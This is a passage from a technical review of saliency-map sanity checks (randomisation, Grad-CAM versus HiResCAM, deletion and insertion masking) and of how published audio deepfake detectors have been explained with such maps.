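Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed, even when every layer was random. For example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays and for a completely random network, and both maps looked like sensible drawings of the bones.

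Gradient × input and integrated gradients both multiply by the input, and their maps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomised. A viewer looking only at the outline would have noticed little difference, but the signs had changed, so that pixels that had counted for the class now counted against it, and vice versa.

Whether two maps count as similar depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues used four. Two were Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels by value, computed once with the signs and once without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the mean, variance and covariance of the two maps in small windows. The fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random noise and got values within 0.005 of zero on all four. For integrated gradients on Inception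 v3, the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as they reset the top layers, while the other measures stayed high.

Grad-CAM shows the same dependence. It counts as passing, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed near the top of the range, close to the scores of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which probably keeps their SSIM high whatever the weights are.

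### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the maps of a trained and an untrained network may be similar even when the method that produced them is sound. Because an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, both networks will respond to it, and a good map of either should highlight it. The two maps are then similar and both correct, so their similarity cannot be used to judge the method. The task is a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

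They therefore designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now produced clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks. With the paired photographs, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the untrained network's map covered both pictures.

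The evidence consists largely of example maps, which weakens it somewhat because the debate began with a warning against judging maps by eye. But the objection doesn't depend on these examples, and it applies fairly strongly to speech. A clean recording from ASVspoof 2019 contains little besides a single voice. A trained detector may well rely on that voice, but an untrained one will respond to it too. PartialSpoof is closer to the paired photographs because its clips contain real and generated speech of similar loudness, so a map that follows energy alone would highlight both.

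Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a method producing pure random noise does as well on the test as any method can. Its maps are unrelated to each other, and the expected SSIM of two unrelated maps is close to its minimum, which counts as a good score. Gradients in deep networks are rather noisy, which may partly explain why they pass.

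They also show that a faithful map should keep some of its structure after a reset. Suppose the activations in one group are all at least K times as large as those in another, and someone draws new weights for the next layer from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the groups have n_L and n_S members, the probability that the small activations outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones is

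P = 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(n_S / n_L)).

For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. Large activations therefore tend to keep their influence when the layers above them become random, and an accurate map will still highlight them.

In the six-cell example, the trained weights give cell 5 the most influence on the verdict. After a reset with weights of equal spread, the typical contribution of cell 1 is 9 / 1.2 = 7.5 times that of cell 5, so an accurate map would change a great deal. If a detector relies on loudness, however, an accurate map would highlight the loud cells before the reset and probably after it too, so it would seem to have failed despite being accurate both times.

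Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues reset one convolution near the output of ResNet-34, an image classifier with such connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. The network still worked in much the same way, so we would not expect its map to change much. RawNet2 and AASIST also contain residual blocks with skip connections, so resetting a single convolution in one of them could be equally inconclusive.

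Randomisation tests can conflict with tests that blur parts of the image. In each of 1,000 photographs, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better on this test than gradients or integrated gradients, although it does worse under randomisation. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the network should change the map, but they recommend using randomisation tests only to pass or fail a method, never to rank the methods that pass.

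### What passing proves

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the reset test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. A map that passes depends on the weights, but not necessarily in the right way. Reversing the sign of every contribution in the six-cell example produces a map that changes with the weights exactly as much as the correct one but is wrong about every cell. A map that passes can also change when someone merely resamples the clip.

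The shuffled-label test is slightly more informative than resetting the weights, because it compares two networks that have both learned something. If a detector's map looks the same after training on shuffled labels, the map doesn't reflect the difference between bona fide and spoofed speech. It may still reflect the architecture, or features that help the network memorise clips. The test requires a complete second training run, while resetting weights takes seconds.

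Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A failure shows that, for these clips, the picture cannot be used to distinguish a trained detector from an untrained one, though given Yona and Greenfeld's objection it doesn't show that the method would fail on every task. The narrower conclusion is usually enough for judging a published figure, since the figure was meant to show something about one trained detector on those clips.

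### Raw feature maps under the test

Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps, which depend on a class score. A raw feature map does much worse on such a test, because the network computes it from the input upwards, without using the layers above it. Resetting all of those later layers, starting from the output, therefore leaves the map unchanged. In the six-cell example, replacing the weights 0.02, 10 and −2 with any other numbers leaves all the activations as they were. The maps before and after the reset would match perfectly on any measure of similarity, even though the detector's verdicts had become random.

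The map starts to change only when the reset reaches the layer that produces it. Even then, it may go on looking plausible. Consider a single untrained convolution with 3-by-3 filters, applied to a spectrogram in which silence has the value 0 and a steady harmonic is a horizontal line with the value h. Ignore the constant b. When the filter's row i lies on the harmonic, it produces

Y = h · (W(i, −1) + W(i, 0) + W(i, 1)) = h · rᵢ.

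The output therefore has three rows around the harmonic, with values h · r₋₁, h · r₀ and h · r₁, and the network sets the negative ones to zero. If the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, each row sum rᵢ is negative with probability 1/2, and all three are negative with probability 1/8. So about seven in eight untrained filters produce a bright line along the harmonic, and the line gets brighter as the harmonic gets louder.

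Averaging the channels makes the tracing more reliable. If each weight comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a row sum has a standard deviation of √3 · σ, and the expected value of the output after the negative values have gone is

E[max(0, h · rᵢ)] = h · √3 · σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.69 · h · σ.

The average over many untrained channels is roughly a blurred copy of the spectrogram, with the harmonics in the right places and the loudest ones brightest. Anyone who expects a detector to attend to speech would find this convincing evidence that it does.

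Many real front ends, however, take the logarithm of the energy, which makes silence a large negative number, or shift the values so that their mean is zero. Silence then has a large magnitude too, and about half of the untrained filters respond to it strongly, because a negative input times a negative sum of weights is positive. The picture may show speech, silence or both, depending on the channel. In every case, its outlines follow those of the spectrogram and are unrelated to synthesis.

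Adebayo and colleagues derived a related result for gradients. In a network with one convolution whose outputs are added up, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring outputs are above zero. In a uniform area, the outputs are all above zero or all below, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge show up in the map. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may hold for deeper networks. On a spectrogram, the edges are the borders of harmonics and the starts and ends of words.

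Multiplying a map by its input makes the input more visible in the map, even when the model's weights are random. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared integrated gradients with and without this final multiplication. They reset a photograph classifier's weights to random values in steps. After the third step, the maps without the multiplication looked like noise, while the maps with it still showed the object. The structural similarity score (SSIM) was about half as high without the multiplication. DSVAE's published pictures are also maps multiplied by their input, so they have the same weakness.

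Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that results for photographs did not carry over to text. In a text classifier, integrated gradients changed quickly under the reset with or without the multiplication. To get one value per word, they summed the map over the hundreds of numbers that represent the word, and positive and negative values cancelled. The results for photographs may not carry over to speech either. A detector based on wav2vec 2.0 resembles the text classifier because it represents each moment as a vector of unordered numbers, but it also resembles a photograph classifier because loud and quiet passages still differ visibly along the time axis.

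A researcher can easily draw the same channel average, for the same clip and on the same colour scale, for the trained detector and an untrained copy, and compute the rank correlation of each map with the spectrogram's energy. If the two maps are alike, the figure reflects the architecture and the clip rather than the training. For a detector with a pretrained front end such as wav2vec 2.0, it is also useful to compare the maps with those from the front end before any training on spoofed speech. Anything already present in those earlier maps cannot come from learning to tell real speech from fake.

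### Randomisation tests on sound

The closest experiments with sound use music and environmental noise. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, split a piece of music into instruments, switch the instruments on and off in all combinations, and fit a linear model that gives each instrument a weight in the classifier's output. They applied this to ten untrained networks that take mel spectrograms as input, using one excerpt per test song for each network. The explanations behaved randomly, which is the correct result for untrained networks. The method has an advantage over any heatmap here because it returns about four numbers, one per instrument, and so produces no outline that could look meaningful by accident.

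Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, ran the cascading reset on a classifier of environmental sounds and used SSIM to compare the maps before and after. Grad-CAM's maps barely changed. This seems to contradict the finding that Grad-CAM passes this test on photographs, but the choice of measure may explain the difference, since Grad-CAM's SSIM was also high on photographs.

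The conflict that Binder and colleagues found also appears with the sound classifier. Paissan and colleagues removed the parts of the spectrogram that each map highlighted and recorded the fall in the class's output. The fall averaged 0.17 for Grad-CAM and between 0.03 and 0.07 for the other gradient methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients. Grad-CAM, whose map hardly changed after a reset, was therefore the best of these methods at finding sound that mattered to this classifier. This may be because the classifier relies on the loudest parts of a clip, which a coarse map tends to cover with or without training.

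A more recent method, the wavelet attribution method (WAM), has passed a reset test, but not on sound. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) compute the gradient of the class score with respect to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A wavelet is a short oscillation with a definite position and scale. Fine-scale coefficients describe rapid change at one moment, and coarse-scale coefficients describe slow change over a longer stretch. For audio, WAM uses the waveform's wavelet coefficients directly, so it needs no spectrogram. One version averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and the other integrates it along a path from a blank input.

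Kasmi and colleagues ran the reset test on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. The correlation between the original and new maps fell significantly as they randomised more layers, so WAM depends on the weights. They say they reset the layers in order from the first convolution to the final layer, the reverse of the cascade in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Resetting the first layers destroys the strong activations that, according to Binder and colleagues, otherwise keep a map similar, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Their experiments on sound, with 400 clips from a collection of environmental recordings, measured how the classifier's output changed as they removed or restored coefficients, but did not include a reset.

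The correlation fell less for the version of WAM that integrates along a path than for the other version. Kasmi and colleagues attribute this to a general bias of neural networks towards low frequencies, which even random networks have. Coarse scales therefore receive a large share of the map before any training. In speech, these scales contain the fundamental frequency and lower harmonics of the voice. If audio networks have the same bias, much of the pattern in a map that emphasises the low part of the voice may come from the network's design.

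## Grad-CAM and other maps weighted by the verdict

A raw feature map doesn't show what the network does with the activations afterwards. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) recovers part of this by weighting each channel according to its effect on a class score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *Grad-CAM* (2016), and several groups have since applied it to audio deepfake detectors.

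### The calculation

Let y be the network's output for one class before any softmax, and Aₖᵢ the activation of channel k in cell i of the chosen layer. The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖᵢ is the rate at which y changes when that activation changes very slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all Z cells, which gives one weight per channel:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖᵢ.

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative results to zero:

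Lᵢ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖᵢ).

Selvaraju and colleagues set the negative values to zero because they wanted to see only the evidence for the chosen class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, a region that counts against "cat" probably belongs to the dog. A deepfake detector usually has just two classes, so a map for the spoof class leaves out all the evidence for bona fide speech.

In the six-cell detector described earlier, the gradient in every cell is the channel's weight divided by six, so the weighted sum in each cell is exactly that cell's contribution to the score. Cell 5, which contains the synthesiser's tone, now stands out with a value of 2.0. Cell 2, the brightest in the channel average, contributes −0.97, so it disappears from the map. The map also no longer depends on each channel's arbitrary units.

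With the negative values cut off, the map adds up to 2.07, although the score is 1.1, and a viewer can't tell that a breath cancelled almost half of the evidence. If the breath had produced an activation of 7 instead of 3, the score would have been −0.23 and the verdict bona fide, but the map would have been exactly the same. A second map, for the bona fide class, would show the difference.

Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 is as misleading here as it is for raw feature maps. In the clip with the much weaker tone, the loudest cell would appear white even though it contributes only 0.03 and the detector accepts the clip as real.

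### When the map equals the contributions

Grad-CAM is exact in the six-cell example because only averaging and a linear layer follow the feature map. Every cell of a channel then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses nothing. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove that in such networks Grad-CAM gives the same picture as their own method, HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

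Hᵢ = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aₖᵢ) · Aₖᵢ.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ when the final linear layer has a separate weight for each cell. Take one channel with two cells, activations of 3 and 1, and weights of 0 and 4. The score is 4 and comes entirely from the second cell. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to 2, which gives the cells values of 6 and 2. The first cell is three times as bright as the second, although it contributes nothing to the score. HiResCAM gives the cells' actual contributions, 0 and 4.

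Draelos and Carin found such deviations for all 20 kinds of object in a collection of photographs. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to paid online workers. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object, so Grad-CAM tended to look like the better explanation even though it was less accurate.

Neither method has a guarantee if further nonlinear layers follow the feature map. Suppose the six-cell detector took each channel's maximum, much as AASIST does, instead of its average. The loudness channel's activations are 9, 8, 7, 1, 0 and 5, so only cell 1 determines its maximum. Grad-CAM still makes cell 2 eight ninths as bright as cell 1 in this channel. HiResCAM assigns the channel's whole contribution, 0.02 × 9 = 0.18, to cell 1. But silencing cell 1 would lower the score by only 0.02, because the 8 in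 cell 2 would become the new maximum. The gradient doesn't predict this because it describes the effect of a small change, and removing a sound is a large change.

Draelos and Carin also object to judging a map by how well it overlaps with the object. A classifier may recognise trains by their tracks, in which case an accurate map highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train. Likewise, on PartialSpoof, a map that misses the synthetic segment may be an accurate map of a detector that uses something else. If there is a mathematical reason to trust the map, we can learn something about the detector from the overlap.

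### Splices in partially spoofed speech

In *How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what a detector relies on using PartialSpoof, a dataset whose labels divide a fake clip into five kinds of frame: real speech, real non-speech, spoofed speech, spoofed non-speech, and the splices where real and spoofed audio overlap. They averaged Grad-CAM values over whole test sets instead of showing only a picture.

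Liu and colleagues' detector has a large wav2vec 2.0 model as its front end, followed by a single residual block of one-dimensional convolutions, pooling and a linear layer. They designed this short back end because the detector they started from had many layers that reduced the time resolution and might have diluted the gradient.

They define *Relative Contribution Quantification* (RCQ) for each kind of frame c as

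RCQ(c) = (S̄c − S̄all) / S̄all × 100%,

where S̄c is the mean Grad-CAM value over all frames of that kind in the test set and S̄all is the mean over all frames. An RCQ of +25 means that the average frame of this kind has a value 25% above the overall average.

Liu and colleagues trained one copy of the detector on PartialSpoof and another on ASVspoof 2019, whose fake clips are fake throughout. The table gives the RCQs for fake clips from PartialSpoof's evaluation set. The last row comes from a later replication.

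| Training data and class score | Real speech | Spoofed speech | Splices | Real non-speech | Spoofed non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof, spoof | −0.6 | −0.9 | +25.4 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| PartialSpoof, bona fide | −8.6 | −4.6 | +58.0 | +10.2 | −1.1 |
| ASVspoof 2019, spoof | −3.6 | +25.8 | +21.7 | −33.4 | −7.9 |
| ASVspoof 2019, bona fide | −7.1 | −27.2 | +37.0 | +38.7 | +15.3 |
| Replication, PartialSpoof | −31.4 | −12.1 | +59.7 | +40.5 | +35.6 |

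The copy trained on PartialSpoof had an EER of 0.73% and gave splices the highest values for both class scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that this copy concentrates on splices. The copy trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 3.60% and, for the spoof score, gave spoofed speech the highest value.

The two spoof rows suggest a slightly different account. Training on PartialSpoof barely raised the figure for splices, from 21.7 to 25.4, but lowered the figure for spoofed speech much more, from +25.8 to −0.9, about the same as real speech. Liu and colleagues suggest that the copy trained on ASVspoof 2019 highlights splices because most of them are non-speech. This fits that copy's bona fide score, but not its spoof score, where non-speech is well below average.

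RCQ also compares single frames, so it doesn't give each kind's share of the map's total value. If splices made up 10% of the frames, an RCQ of +25.4 would give them 12.5% of the total. RCQ also doesn't show how large the values are in absolute terms. In a fake clip, the map for the bona fide score may be faint everywhere, so a value 58% above average could still be very small. Still, it is odd that splices rank highest for both classes, because they should be dark on the bona fide map if they counted only as evidence of spoofing. One possible reason is that splices produce large activations in many channels, some of which count for each class.

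Liu and colleagues also looked at fake clips that the detector wrongly accepted. In these clips, splices were 10.4% below average and spoofed speech was 27.7% above it. They infer that the detector makes these errors partly because it fails to attend to the splices. But a map for the spoof score shows the evidence that raises that score. If splices usually supply this evidence, a clip with a low spoof score will tend to show less of it at the splices, whatever the reason for the low score. For instance, the splice may have been unusually smooth.

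### The replication and what splices prove

Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026), in *WeDefense*, repeated the analysis with their open-source toolkit for detecting fake audio. Some people worked on both the original study and the toolkit, so the replication is not independent. The detector used the same kind of back end with a different pretrained speech model, XLSR-53, and had an EER of 1.41%. Splices again had the highest RCQ, and Zhang and colleagues report that their results agree with the original ones.

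The agreement is partial. In the replication, non-speech of both kinds is more than 35% above average, while in the original spoof map it is close to average. The replicated detector could equally well be described as favouring everything that isn't speech. Changing the pretrained model and the training routine evidently changed much of the pattern, so generalising from either detector is risky.

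The toolkit's tutorial, *Explainable AI (XAI) for Partially Spoofed Audio Detection with Grad-CAM* by Liu, uses the averaged gradients of standard Grad-CAM, while the formula in the 2024 paper multiplies each activation by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does. The tutorial describes the network's pooling as attentive, meaning it weights some frames more than others. The gradients therefore differ between frames, and the two methods produce different maps. With plain average pooling, the maps would be the same.

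Liu recommends comparing the map with speech and silence labels, ignoring the first and last 100 milliseconds, and trying several thresholds. The tutorial also scales the maps to between 0 and 1 and marks frames above 0.5 as spoofed. If it scales each clip's map separately, every clip whose map has a positive value will contain at least one marked frame, including real clips, so a threshold on such a map can't replace the detector's score.

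Even a reliable finding that a detector attends to splices would not show that it detects synthesis. A splice is a trace of editing, so joining two real recordings produces one, and an entirely synthetic clip may contain none. In PartialSpoof, the fake clips contain splices and the bona fide clips don't, so splices are a shortcut that separates the classes almost perfectly. A detector that relies on splices could label a real interview fake because a journalist cut out a cough.

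Zhang and colleagues' tests on other data are consistent with this. Their best detector trained on PartialSpoof had an EER of 0.80% on that dataset but 34.5% on ASVspoof 5, whose fake clips are fake throughout. A detector trained on ASVspoof 5 also did worse on the other dataset, with an EER of 8.1% on ASVspoof 5 and 20.2% on PartialSpoof. The datasets also differ in speakers, microphones and synthesisers, so splices may account for only part of the gap. A more direct test would be to splice real recordings together in the same way and see whether the detector labels them fake.

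### Separate maps for the two classes

*Why Do You Say It Like That?* (Taylor, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) computes one Grad-CAM map for the spoof score and another for the bona fide score. Both maps can be bright for the same clip, whatever its true label. Together they show the evidence that a single map cuts off, such as the breath in cell 2.

Grad-CAM is also exact for their type of detector. A frozen WavLM model extracts the features, which pass through a single 512-channel convolutional block, then average pooling, then a linear layer. If the map comes from the block's final output, each value, before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones, is proportional to that frame's contribution to the score. The map is exact only for this last step, because WavLM has already mixed information from the whole clip into each frame.

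Taylor and colleagues treat the maps as "intermediate attribution signals", not as finished explanations. They transcribe each clip with a speech recogniser, align the transcript with the audio, and average the map over each pause and each phoneme (a distinct sound of a language, such as the vowel in "go"). They compare these averages across the 16 spoofing attacks in ASVspoof 5's evaluation set of 680,774 clips. The detector's EER on this set was 8.52%.

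With so many clips, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so the size of an effect is more informative. The strongest effect was for the vowel in "go", where the attack explained 13.5% of the variation in the spoof map. Pauses and other non-speech accounted for 7% to 25% of the maps' total value, depending on the attack. The bona fide map tended to peak near the boundaries between phonemes, and the spoof map in the interior of phonemes. Peaks near a boundary were typically 10 to 15 milliseconds from it, and interior peaks 37 to 56 milliseconds. The speech model produces a vector only about every 20 milliseconds, so this difference is one or two frames.

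The differences between attacks may partly reflect how well the detector recognised them. In a network of this kind, the map's values add up to the score, apart from a constant, before Grad-CAM sets the negative ones to zero. An attack with low spoof scores will therefore tend to have a dimmer spoof map for every phoneme, even if no phoneme is especially important for detecting it. Dividing each map by its total would reduce this effect.

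Taylor and colleagues warn that Grad-CAM does not directly establish what caused a verdict, and that a highlighted phoneme may merely coincide with some other acoustic property. They plan to test this by removing phonemes. In places they interpret their results more boldly, for example when they write that the detector relies on transitions between sounds to recognise human speech. This is a good hypothesis given the maps, and removing or smoothing the transitions would test it.

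*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of visual deepfakes, compares the importance that Grad-CAM gives to a region with how much the fake probability falls when that region is removed. Across 20 generators, the better the detector recognised a generator's fakes, the more closely the two measures agreed (correlation 0.94). For generators that it recognised badly, the map's values were unrelated to the real effects. If this also holds for speech, Taylor and colleagues' maps are least reliable for the two attacks with EERs above 20%, where an explanation would be most useful.

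### Artefacts read from a heatmap

In *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning*, Shahriar (2026) draws much stronger conclusions from Grad-CAM. The detector computes three mel spectrograms of each clip, with fine, medium and coarse time steps, and passes each through the same three convolutional layers. It averages each of the 128 final channels to give one vector per spectrogram. An attention layer then mixes information across the three vectors, and the detector classifies their mean.

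The figures show maps at each resolution for three datasets. For re-recorded speech from the Fake-or-Real (FoR) collection, Shahriar writes that the spread of the bright areas suggests the detector attends to traces of playback and recording, such as reverberation and the colouring added by a microphone. For In-the-Wild, Shahriar describes the fine-resolution activations as informative about synthesis artefacts. In the discussion, Shahriar goes further and says that the maps and error rates together give confidence that the detector learns generalisable cues instead of dataset-specific artefacts.

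The maps can't support this, because nobody independently identified the sounds under the bright areas. The reading of the re-recorded speech is also doubtful because traces of playback seem to be present in both real and fake clips, and so could do little to separate them. That subset contains 8,935 real and 8,935 fake clips, the same numbers as the version it was apparently made from, so both classes appear to have gone through the loudspeaker and microphone.

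Grad-CAM's averaging does no harm within each resolution, because the network itself averages every channel. But the attention layer then combines the three vectors nonlinearly, so the maps don't add up to the score, and their relative brightness doesn't show how much each resolution contributed.

Shahriar tested the components of the detector. On the re-recorded clips, the EER rose from 4.54% to 6.15% without the training term that aligns the three resolutions, to 8.46% with a single resolution, and to 26.1% when simple averaging replaced the attention layer. These results show that the components help on this dataset, but they are equally compatible with a detector that uses the three resolutions to measure a shortcut more accurately. Shahriar reports no test that removed the highlighted sound.

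The lowest error rate in the paper, 0.16% on ASVspoof 2019, is also little evidence of whether the model relies on shortcuts. Shahriar measured it on the development set, which he also used to choose the best version of the model, rather than on the evaluation set, which contains unfamiliar attacks.

### Maps built into the detector

A designer can make the verdict depend on a map instead of computing the map afterwards. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interpretable Temporal Class Activation Representation for Audio Spoofing Detection*, do this with a detector that distinguishes three classes: bona fide, synthesised and converted speech. Its front end, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model, produces a sequence of frames. The detector adds a vector that summarises the whole clip, giving more weight to frames it scores as important.

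A first classifier computes a provisional score zₖ for each class k from this sequence. The network also computes a weight M(c, k) for each channel c and class k. In essence, the temporal class activation at time t is

zₖ · M(c, k) · S(t, c),

where S(t, c) is the activation of channel c at time t. A second classifier averages the result over the frames, treats the summary vector separately, and gives the final verdict. The structure resembles Grad-CAM, with learned channel weights instead of averaged gradients.

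The detector reached an EER of 0.51% on ASVspoof 2019. Training it with two classes instead of three raised the EER to 4.26%, mostly because it then missed converted speech. The built-in map therefore did not reduce accuracy, and it distinguishes between kinds of fake, which an ordinary spoof map doesn't.

The picture shows each frame in the colour of a class, with stronger colours for larger contributions. But neither zₖ nor M(c, k) depends on time, so all the variation along the time axis comes from the activations. The provisional score also scales every frame by the same amount. A clip that the first classifier classifies as synthesised speech will therefore tend to have that class's colour throughout, whatever the individual frames contain.

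Li and Zhang observed that three voice-conversion attacks appeared in the colour of synthesised speech. The systems behind these attacks do convert a synthetic voice, and Li and Zhang take this as a sign that the detector has learned the traces of each method. It may have, but the colour mainly reflects the verdict on the whole clip and adds little evidence about where the traces are.

The summary vector has no position on the time axis, so the map can't show its effect on the verdict. Removing it raised the EER from 0.51% to 1.12%, so it does matter. Li and Zhang illustrate the map with selected clips and leave locating the fake parts of partially spoofed speech to future work.

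*Anomaly Detection and Localization for Speech Deepfakes via Feature Pyramid Matching* (Coletta, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) connects the map more closely to the verdict. The system has two networks of the same design. The teacher was trained to identify speakers, and the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's feature maps in three layers, using only real speech. The student should reproduce them less accurately for synthetic speech, since it wasn't trained on any.

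The system normalises both networks' activations, computes the squared differences between them, and combines these into an anomaly map over time and frequency. The score is the mean of the map's N cells:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the anomaly in cell i. A cell's brightness is thus its contribution to the score, apart from the constant 1/N. No gradient is necessary, no layers follow, and the problem of the six-cell example doesn't arise.

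Coletta and colleagues also checked the map against a known answer. They converted a real recording to a mel spectrogram and resynthesised it with a neural vocoder. Because the two versions are aligned in time, their difference shows where the vocoder changed the sound. They report that the anomaly map of the resynthesised version closely matches this difference, while the map of the original is nearly empty. Since brightness equals contribution in this system, the match is evidence about the detector itself. The evidence comes from a single clip, though, and they give no numerical measure of the match.

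Training on real speech alone also keeps the detector from learning shortcuts tied to particular fakes, such as splices. In tests with many speakers, its EER on In-the-Wild was 11.3%, compared with 40.9% for RawNet2. Coletta and colleagues lowered it to 5.7% by rescaling the differences with statistics from a small set of real recordings. RawNet2 did better on ASVspoof 2019, where it had trained on both real and fake speech, with an EER of 10.6% against 15.6% for the rescaled version.

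The map doesn't show why a cell is anomalous. The student can fail on any sound that is rare in its training data, including an unfamiliar microphone, background noise or an unusual voice. As in any deep feature map, the cause may also lie some distance from the bright area. On another collection, the Purdue speech dataset, the EER was 30.6% even with rescaling. The score is the map's average brightness, so many real recordings in that collection must have had brighter maps than many of the fakes.

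## Masking experiments that test what a map highlights

Few detectors have a map that adds up to the score, as the one by Coletta and colleagues does. For the others, researchers can test a map by masking, which means removing part of the input, running the detector again and seeing how the score changes. If a highlighted region matters to the verdict, removing it should change the score more than removing a random region of the same size. Researchers need this comparison because almost any damage to a clip changes the score somewhat.

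### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers. The deletion test removes pixels one after another, starting with those brightest on the map, and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. With a good map, the probability falls early, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

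The six-cell detector, whose numbers are invented, illustrates both. Its score for the example clip is 1.1, and removing a cell subtracts that cell's contribution. The table shows the score as cells are removed. The first row removes them in order of their brightness in the channel average, the second removes them in order of their contribution, and the last gives the average over all possible orders.

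| Order of removal | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4) | 1.10 | 2.07 | 2.04 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Contribution (5, 1, 3, 6, 4, 2) | 1.10 | −0.90 | −0.93 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0 | −0.70 |
| Random | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.55 |

The picture of the channel average does worse than chance, because its brightest cell contains the breath and removing it raises the spoof score.

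The insertion test gives areas of −0.35, 1.80 and 0.55. In each row the two areas add up to 1.1, the score of the whole clip. This happens whenever a detector's score is just the sum of its cells, because at each step insertion has restored the same cells that deletion has removed. The insertion test therefore adds information only when cells interact, as they do in real networks, where the two tests can favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts close to a real image and favours sharp maps, while insertion starts far from one and favours spread-out maps.

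*Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (2026) reports a smaller deletion area when deletion followed the map's order than when the order was random. The areas were 0.605 and 0.719 for one task, and 0.507 and 0.688 for another. This comparison shows that the maps contain information about what the classifier uses, which a reader could not have concluded from the 0.605 alone.

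The random baseline also matters for deepfake detectors, as Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024) found in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*. They trained two networks to distinguish real recordings from synthetic speech, one on Tacotron 2 output and the other on FastSpeech 2 output. Then they multiplied each spectrogram by 1 − M, where M is the map, and measured how far the class probability fell. It fell by at most 0.002, whichever method produced the map. One reason is that such a mask only weakens the sound. A cell with a map value of 0.6 keeps 40% of its magnitude, so the network may still recognise the cue.

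Gupta and colleagues therefore removed whole phonemes, choosing those with the highest map values. With maps from integrated gradients, the probability fell by 0.10 for Tacotron 2 and 0.35 for FastSpeech 2. Removing the same number of random phonemes lowered it by 0.037 and 0.27, so about three quarters of the fall for FastSpeech 2 came from removing phonemes at all, regardless of which ones. With maps from plain gradients, the fall for Tacotron 2 was only 0.015, less than for random phonemes. For each synthesiser, Gupta and colleagues also chose whether to ignore the signs of the map values and whether to average or add them up within a phoneme, based on which gave the larger falls. This tuning may account for part of the advantage over random removal.

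### Four maps of one detector

Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, compared four kinds of map on large datasets. They used the detector by Tak and colleagues that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST. Its equal error rate was 0.2% on ASVspoof 2019 and 10.8% on In-the-Wild.

They designed one of the maps for Transformers. In each Transformer layer, the method multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, sets negative products to zero and averages over the layer's heads. This gives a square table Ā with one row and one column per time step. A second table, R, keeps track of how information spreads from layer to layer. It starts as the identity matrix, in which each step depends only on itself, and changes at every layer:

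R ← R + Ā · R.

After the last layer, row t of R shows how much each input step has fed into output step t. Image Transformers often have a summary position whose row can serve as the map. This detector has none, so Grinberg and colleagues use a method they call Gradient Average Transformer Relevancy (GATR). They subtract the identity matrix from R and average all the rows, giving more weight to rows with larger attention gradients in the last layer.

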